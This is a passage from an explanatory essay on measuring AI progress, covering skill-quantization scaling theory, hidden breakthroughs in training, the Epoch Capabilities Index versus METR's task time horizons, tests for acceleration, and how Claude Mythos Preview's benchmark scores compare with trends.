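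For large n, an integral approximates the sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, which gives

L ≈ v + (u − v)n^(−α)/(αζ(α+1))

The distance from the floor v is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned. With α = 1, for example, a model that has learned 10 skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8% of tokens. That share falls to 3.0% after 20 skills and 1.5% after 40. If each skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, the eleventh skill lowers the average loss by only 0.01 nats. The model learns each skill in a single step, but the steps soon become too small to see in the average loss.

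If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). If learning a skill instead requires a certain number of examples, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. Kaplan and colleagues, however, found a larger exponent for data than for parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

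The exponent also depends on the order of learning. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) considers skills whose importance falls with rank k as k^(−1.6). Learning them in order of importance gives an exponent of 0.6. If the learner instead leaves gaps, and the unbroken sequence of learned skills starting from the most important grows only as the fourth root of the training budget, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40.

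Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 parity tasks, in which the kth most common task appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4). The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, which confirms that sudden learning on individual tasks can produce a smooth power law.

The theory fits real language models less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss fell sharply between one model size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, which is possible but makes the theory hard to test, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even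 the sharp drops could be noise, because there was only one run of each size.

They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping tokens that would change the smallest model's weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. This is a very weak test, because the uncertainty was at least 0.2, which makes the result compatible with values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44.

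If the model is right, new skills could appear suddenly but predictably. A forecaster could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, work out its place in the sequence, and calculate the model size at which it should appear.

### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning in periods when the loss curve was smooth. They examined the loss on individual tokens. Because even a single token may depend on several skills, they also divided the change in its loss among the directions in which the weights move at each training step. One direction's contribution is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Their method, POLCA, adds up these contributions over time and groups tokens with similar curves.

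The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the tokens that required carrying a one. In the best group, 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when tokens were grouped using POLCA. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical pattern, some of which showed sudden changes while their ordinary loss was smooth.

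The carrying result shows that the average loss curve conceals a recognizable skill. The evidence that the model learned such skills suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if it starts after the ordinary loss has levelled off, and they date its start to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point. They found late breakthroughs in about 36% of POLCA's groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss, but these figures measure when the breakthroughs start, not how steep they are. The researchers also choose the directions that determine the curves, and they regard the best choice as an open question. A sharp fall along one direction may coincide with a rise along another, in which case the model's predictions need not change abruptly.

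*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its loss curves showed nothing unusual, but statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words changed together at a distinct point in training. Hong and Hong present this as a real reorganization inside the model. But the number of correct words is an exact-match score, so it can rise sharply for the same reason as accuracy on long sums.

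### From small models to large ones

Averaging can hide sudden changes in a model of any size. Whether such changes are common in large models is an open question, because most of the experiments that examine them closely used networks with fewer than 50 million parameters.

Grokking probably transfers least to large language models, because it involves many passes through a small set of examples, while these models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between the training and test losses disappeared, although both still dropped sharply. The parity plateau doesn't depend on repeated data, since Barak and colleagues mostly used new examples at every step. But they leave open whether real tasks in language or programming contain similar problems, in which partial knowledge doesn't help.

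The internal measures are even harder to transfer. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one simple task, and larger models use many more mechanisms for much harder tasks. POLCA requires a lot of computation and saving copies of the model frequently, which may be impractical at large scale.

Results from larger language models are mixed. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), the perplexity study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, also examined BIG-Bench tasks on which performance rose suddenly with model size. Within training runs, the models learned these tasks gradually, although their scores fluctuated a lot. By contrast, OLMo 7B abruptly improved at matching answers to their letters during a single run.

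## Capability index and task length: a straight line and an exponential from similar data

Two of the best-known graphs of AI progress compare finished models from many companies by release date, but they look very different. The first shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best models' scores at each date have risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The second shows the 50% time horizon, which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, calculates from how long tasks take people. It has grown exponentially, so its curve keeps getting steeper on a linear axis.

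The formulas behind the two graphs are almost the same. Much of the contrast comes from plotting a quantity in one graph and its logarithm in the other.

### How many benchmarks become one index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale with the formula

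score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The discrimination α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The link function σ, here the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, models that are one, two and three units above the benchmark score 73%, 88% and 95%.

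This is an item response model, a method psychologists developed for exams. The usual version models each question separately, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because many testers publish only average scores.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. If model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, B is one unit above that benchmark and two units above A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

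Real scores never agree this neatly, so a program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. They didn't give the program any release dates, so the method doesn't force progress over time to follow a straight line. The best models still improved fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap between those two models can be compared with other gaps, but the values don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% better", because the zero point is arbitrary.

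Epoch AI goes further, saying that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. The first claim requires ECI to be an interval scale, which depends on the link function.

### What the link function decides

Ho and colleagues also tried a different link function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so there is almost no reason in the data to prefer either. But the two functions imply different gaps in capability between the same scores. If four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark, the logistic curve makes these roughly equal steps in capability, while the straight line makes them steps of 23, 15 and 7, which looks like a slowdown.

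The effect on the full index is probably much smaller. Most leading models score in the middle range on at least a few benchmarks, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. A different link function would raise or lower individual models' scores without removing the general rise.

It is harder to defend the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Suppose instead that each benchmark b has its own increasing curve F_b, so that a model's score is F_b(C). Now relabel every model's capability with any strictly increasing continuous function g. Since

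F_b(C) = F_b(g⁻¹(g(C)))

the new capability numbers, combined with suitably altered curves, predict exactly the same scores. The data would then rank the models without showing how far apart they are. It isn't obvious why a multiple-choice science exam and a set of long programming jobs should have the same curve, and if they don't, the claim about equal steps loses its basis.

Even if the benchmarks do share a curve, one choice remains. Write S for e^C and T for e^D. The formula becomes

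score = S^α/(S^α + T^α)

This makes the same predictions from the same data, but if C rises in a straight line, S grows exponentially. Chess ratings can also be written in both forms, since a lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Epoch AI publishes the equivalent of C, and METR publishes something very like S.

### Ability measured in hours

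Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest took about a second (picking the file most likely to contain a password) and the longest about 30 hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model:

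chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the typical time taken by people who completed the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR takes the difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. METR also gives each model its own α, while Epoch AI gives one to each benchmark. Using human time has the advantage of tying the scale to something outside AI testing. But because capability is log h, a steady gain in capability multiplies the number of hours by a constant factor.

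Suppose a test has ten tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model solves every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A model that solves five tasks can handle 16 minutes of work, and each further task solved doubles that length. If each year's best model solves two more tasks than the last, its score rises in a straight line while its task length grows exponentially, quadrupling every year.

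Models improve steadily on such a test, and the time a task takes humans predicts whether models can do it. Both are findings about the models and could have turned out otherwise. The same result appears as a straight line when one plots log h and as an exponential when one plots h.

The two organizations' results also agree fairly well. For models with both measurements, Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly

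exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Capabilities of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 correspond to about 4, 8, 16, 34, 72 and 151 minutes. GPT-4 is at the start of that range and GPT-5 is near the end. On the published scale, a doubling of the horizon took about 5 ECI points when Epoch AI launched the index.

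Still, the two graphs differ in more than scale, because they use different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. Codex has the higher ECI, 156.2 against 155.0, while Opus had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by late March. A change of scale alone could not reverse the order of the two models, but the uncertainty ranges for their ECI values overlap, so this disagreement may be noise.

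### Is the unit an hour or a doubling?

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later, at 719 minutes.

| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon in minutes | 293 | 719 | 426 |
| Doublings from one minute | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| ECI points | 150.0 | 155.0 | 5.0 |

The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire task length of 293 minutes. If minutes were a literal measure of ability, one update would have achieved more than all previous AI research together. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, after more than eight earlier ones, and in ECI points it is a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history, so the result in minutes is not special to these two models.

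The argument for measuring tasks in hours is that hours mean something outside the test. A ten-hour job takes twice as long as a five-hour job whatever one thinks about intelligence, and employers pay for work by the hour. If an AI's value depends on the length of the jobs it can take over, going from 293 to 719 minutes could be worth more than going from zero to 293.

However, METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more human work to fix. METR also cites a result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, where the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could do it. So although hours are a natural unit of task length, they don't necessarily measure usefulness.

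The case for the logarithm starts with how much working time varies between people. On a small set of tasks from METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A horizon in minutes therefore depends on whose working time is measured, by a factor that varies from task to task.

Suppose a more expert group's time on each task, in minutes, is the square root of the contractors' time, so that its advantage grows with the length of the task. The horizons of 293 and 719 minutes become 17 and 27. The latest gain is then 10 minutes, less than the 17 minutes that came before it, so the striking conclusion about Opus 4.6 no longer holds. Measured in doublings, every gain shrinks by half, so the ratio between any two gains stays the same. Using the logarithm therefore makes comparisons between gains less dependent on whose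 times are used.

The models' results also give some direct evidence that equal ratios of human time are much closer to equal steps in difficulty for models than equal numbers of minutes are. Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' average success on each task against the logarithm of human time, and a straight line explained 83% of the variation. Going from one minute to two therefore reduces success about as much as going from one hour to two.

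The logarithm is better for judging whether progress has sped up, and hours are better for judging which jobs an AI could do. But the evidence for the logarithm doesn't show that each doubling, or each ECI point, is an equal amount of intelligence. Epoch AI uses the word "impressive", so one possible test is to ask people how impressive they found each step. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by about 1.0 unit and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by about 0.6, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that sparse data make their estimates for early models unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but the claim that the steps are equal still has no independent support.

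### Fifty per cent, eighty per cent or as good as a person

The 50% in METR's headline measure is a convention. Solving the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/α)

With natural logarithms and an α of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is a ninth, and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth. If α is the same for every model, all these horizons double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, even though the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long.

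The choice of standard matters much more if the standard changes with task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed percentage with the success rate of the people METR timed, who also fail more often on long tasks. The new horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human rate. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the people. But human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so people overtake GPT-5 at about 4.5 hours, which is its horizon under the new standard.

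Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the first horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the second in November 2030.

The gap makes sense once the crossing point is written out. Using m for the model and p for people,

log(crossing point) = (α_m log h_m − α_p log h_p)/(α_m − α_p)

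As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point rises steeply. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a crossing point of 440 minutes. If the denominator halved while the numerator stayed the same, the logarithm of the crossing point would double, and the crossing point would become 440², or about 194,000 minutes. Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40 against the human 0.38, had a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

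*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* warns against taking that number literally. The human curve is also unreliable, because METR considers the participants poorly motivated to finish long tasks. The fitted curve puts people's chance of completing a 16-hour task at 22%. If well-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

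It is reasonable to ask where people still outperform AI, but this measure replaces the 50% horizon with a different quantity that can't be calculated from the horizon alone. It is also very unreliable to extrapolate, because it is the crossing point of two nearly parallel curves. The 1.9 months mostly reflects how close the slopes have become and isn't evidence that the 6.8-month figure is wrong.

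Even "80% reliable" is ambiguous, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 88% chance on a task of average difficulty, a 27% chance on a hard one and a 99% chance on an easy one. Its average across the three is only 71%, because the hard task lowers the average by more than the easy one can raise it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted an item response model that allows for such differences. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes.

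Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version because it fits one curve to all the tasks. The post's author agreed that equating it with the average-task version was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, partly because that model handled researchers' guesses of task length separately. So the direction of any correction is still disputed.

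### How precisely METR can measure a horizon

Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, almost three times the gain over Opus 4.5. Errors tend to shift the estimates for all models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual values. David Rein of METR nevertheless called the measurement "extremely noisy".

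The main problem is that the test still contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The assumed shape of the curve matters more when there are few long tasks to constrain it. METR fitted several reasonable alternatives to the results for Opus 4.6 and found that the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon absurdly fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. Giving every model the same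 slope avoids part of this problem, and this version best predicted results on unseen tasks.

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the drop mainly to the model's strong results on a handful of machine-learning problems. If Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changes, the gain between the two models shrinks from 1.3 doublings to roughly half a doubling and no longer exceeds all earlier progress, even when measured in minutes.

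The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise could lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR has little confidence in the size of the correction. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths, far more than METR has.

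The measure also doesn't describe work in general. In follow-up research, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, but it also found exponential growth in other fields, with different starting points.

METR regards the slope of the long-term trend as more important than any single value, and the evidence for the slope is much better. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, the horizon grew from a few seconds at most to about an hour, which is at least ten doublings. An error of a factor of two at one end changes that count by only one, but it can completely distort a comparison between two neighbouring releases.

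### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both graphs seem to bend upwards in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April of that year, after which the best models improved by 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. Epoch AI later estimated growth of about 8 ECI points a year before the break and 15 after it, and found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. That speed-up means the horizons' doubling time got shorter. Measured in hours, growth would have accelerated even with a constant doubling time.

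Breaks are easy to find in a noisy series. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, describes a more demanding test. It covers four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve on each measure: a single straight line, a pair of separate lines, and six that could bend or accelerate, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, predicted the results that followed, then added one more observation and repeated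 the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for faster progress. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate.

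A single straight line was the best fit only for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

Predicting held-out data is a better test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, but it is still a backtest, and the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they proposed the pair of lines. The three positive results overlap because maths benchmarks also count towards ECI. All three concentrate on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

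The pair of lines combines a jump with a steeper slope, and the evidence for the jump is sturdier. On ECI, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. The first model without this kind of reasoning to score higher was GPT-4.5, at 137.6, five and a half months later. No re-expression can change that order or those dates, so a lead of about five months remains. (The uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, so the true lead could be shorter or longer.)

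The steeper slope, by contrast, depends on the scale. The best non-reasoning models since GPT-4 range from about 126 to 138 and the best reasoning models from 137 to 162, so the two groups barely overlap. Rescaling the index to compress values above 137 could give both lines the same slope without changing any model's rank. The claim that reasoning models improve faster therefore assumes that a point at 150 represents as much improvement as a point at 130.

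A past acceleration also leaves the future trend fairly uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different trends to the ability scores of METR's more recent models, and all four matched the data about equally well. A straight line in log h reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. An accelerating quadratic curve reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. One of the other two curves levels off and almost never reaches either horizon.

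### Could the tests have sped up instead?

Sceptics of the 2024 speed-up point out that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills that reasoning models are good at. The new benchmarks also have higher discrimination, by one estimate about 1.5 times that of the older ones on average, so a small improvement in a model raises its score more than it would on an older benchmark.

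The ECI formula is supposed to correct for this, because it estimates α for each benchmark. The correction works if all the benchmarks have the same logistic shape and measure the same ability. Suppose instead that models have two skills, and that reasoning has always improved by 2 units a year and general knowledge by 0.5. Tests that weight the skills equally show progress of 1.25 units a year. If researchers then switch to tests of reasoning alone, the graph shows a 60% acceleration, to 2 units a year, although each skill is still improving at the same rate as before.

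METR's collection could have a similar problem because it combines two kinds of task. Tasks shorter than a minute are single steps, while most of the longer ones require many correct steps in a row. As with long sums, a small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement on the whole task. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two kinds. If models seem to improve faster when they cross that boundary, the tests could be causing the bends in both graphs, and one bend would not confirm the other.

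This explanation looks weaker for METR than for ECI. Kwa and colleagues also measured models from GPT-4 onwards without the short tasks, which removes the boundary. The doubling time from 2023 to 2025 was 191 days, close to the 212 days for the full collection since 2019. It fell to about three months when they used only models from 2024, which suggests faster progress even without the short tasks. However, they had only two models from 2023 and did not trust the shorter trend enough to extrapolate it.

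Another possible source of error, according to METR, is that researchers estimated how long most of its longest tasks take humans instead of timing them. If people would finish the "eight-hour" tasks in four hours, one doubling in the recent trend comes from the estimates, and the acceleration in 2025 is smaller than it looks.

The WeirdML result does little to settle the matter, because two explanations fit the absence of a bend on a single unchanged benchmark equally well. New tests may have caused the bend elsewhere, or Epoch AI may be right that WeirdML's format gives reasoning models little chance to use their new skills.

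Epoch AI could check more directly whether the bend remains by recalculating the index with several link functions. It could also score each model only on benchmarks that existed before the model did, or let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after that benchmark. Another check would use only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or only those released around the time of the break.

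Even people who distrust the tests expect the bend to survive a change of link function, and to weaken only slightly if older benchmarks count for more. They would not take its survival as proof of a real acceleration, because all the benchmarks might distort ability in the same way. But if the bend disappeared under a different link function, that would be strong evidence against a real acceleration. This last point seems right, because a bend that depended on the choice between two curves that fit equally well would deserve very little trust.

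Scoring models only on older benchmarks is the more interesting check, since nobody could have designed those tests with the new models in mind. Its weakness is that the newest models answer nearly every question correctly. With an α of 1, going from 50% to 51% on a benchmark counts as 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70. A few mistakes in the answer key could therefore create or hide a bend in the trend when scores are near 100%.

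## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump on some measures and on trend on others

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was so good at attacking software, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. The trend on Anthropic's own capability index turned sharply upwards with this model, but when outsiders converted the model's score to Epoch AI's scale, it was close to the existing trend.

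### Where to put the breakpoint

Anthropic published the first graph in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same kind of formula as the ECI but adds many internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. To test for a speed-up, Anthropic plotted the scores of the Claude models that had set a new company record against their release dates. It then chose one model as the breakpoint, fitted a line to each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

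Anthropic did this with three breakpoints. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the slopes in AECI points a year.

| Breakpoint | Days until Mythos Preview | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The early slope is almost the same in every row. The ratio of 4.28 comes from a two-month late period with one new model, so the ratio is very sensitive to the announcement date. At 67.4 points a year, the late line rises 11 points in 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the same rise would have given a slope of about 45 and a ratio of 2.9.

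The other two ratios are less fragile, but all three depend on the same final point, so they don't confirm one another independently. Ho and colleagues, whose method Anthropic adapted, found that the method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contain none. Anthropic replies that its past trend was steady enough for a real departure to show, and that the ratio stayed fairly stable when families of benchmarks were left out. Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

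The fit also ignores any model that doesn't beat the previous record, so a weaker successor can't lower the late slope. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement but scored below Mythos Preview, so it had no effect on the ratio. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, that model was 1.0 point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the old rate.

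### One company's models or everyone's

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale, but says this is probably slightly too high. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index disagreed with Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself), while maths has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale.

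A reader pointed out in the comments that the outside estimate isn't a separate measurement. Ramez Naam, who made the chart, had converted Anthropic's own AECI values so that Claude models could appear beside those of OpenAI and Google. The choice of benchmarks therefore can't explain why Mythos Preview looks different on the two graphs. The change of units can't explain it either if the conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, because both slopes then change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The line for Claude models still bends on the second graph, but other companies' models fill the space below Mythos Preview.

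Mythos Preview's gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Its estimated score of 161 is 6 points above the 155.0 of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, but only about 2.5 points above the best earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 158.6 in March. A straight line through the record-setting models from September 2024 to March 2026 reaches about 159 in early April, so Mythos Preview would be 2 points above the trend, or about two months ahead of it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 sixteen days later and was about as far above the line. Scores at this level are uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, so neither model clearly departs from the trend.

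No Claude model held the ECI record from September 2024 until June 2026. A company that is behind can improve faster than the industry for a while by catching up, and you can't tell from a graph of only its own models whether it is catching up or the whole industry is speeding up.

The same effect appears on individual benchmarks. The table uses scores from Anthropic's system card, as a commenter listed them in be7a's Hacker News thread *System Card* (2026).

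| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO (olympiad maths) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In maths, Mythos Preview beat its predecessor by 55 points but GPT-5.4 by only 2. That looks like a large jump on a graph of Claude models and a small step on a graph of all models. On SWE-bench Pro, it was at least 20 points ahead of every model in the comparison, so changing the comparison set makes little difference. The science scores are so close to 100% that they can't show much of a gain over any other model.

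R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 published comparisons with rivals and found Mythos Preview ahead in 17, by a median of 13.1 points. This confirms that the lead was broad, but it doesn't show how far the model was ahead of trend, because a point on one benchmark isn't worth the same as a point on another and the count doesn't measure how quickly the rivals were improving.

The right comparison depends on the question. Anthropic wanted to know whether its own research had sped up, so it makes sense to look at its own models. Someone who wants to forecast how capable the best AI will be next year should use the industry's trend, and Mythos Preview changed that forecast very little.

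### At the end of METR's scale

METR's time horizon seemed to offer an independent check, since it uses different tasks and includes models from many companies. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* gives the confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, contains that range. Only about five of the 228 tasks were long enough to test the model at that level. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added this result to its graph.

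The result rules out a weak model, but we can't use it to tell whether the model is on trend or far above it. The test would have produced much the same result whether the true horizon was 20 hours or 40. It has too few hard questions to separate those cases, just as the arithmetic test had too few easy questions to separate the small models that scored zero.

The 80% horizon depends on shorter tasks, of which METR has more. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting had used the usual relationship between AECI and time horizons to predict 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, which some readers took to mean the jump was smaller than expected.

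But the prediction and the measurement were for different versions of the model. METR tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic calculated the AECI score from the version it launched in April. The UK government's AI Security Institute later found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. A similar gap in software engineering is plausible, but METR's list of horizons includes only the early version, so the prediction remains untested.

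Even the early version's 80% horizon of just over three hours is well above the one hour or so that Todd gives for Opus 4.6. That increase is 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at a doubling every four months. METR's 80% figures are so uncertain that this is only weak evidence of a jump, but it doesn't support the view that nothing unusual happened.

The predicted horizons for the launch version also changed when Anthropic recalculated AECI for a later system card, using 11 evaluations instead of 25. They fell by about a sixth, to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. The model hadn't changed, so the drop came entirely from changing the tests and refitting the relationship to them.

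In June, METR (2026) ran a successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". They are also consistent with a larger advance, because METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its size. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

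### Breaking into software and finding the holes

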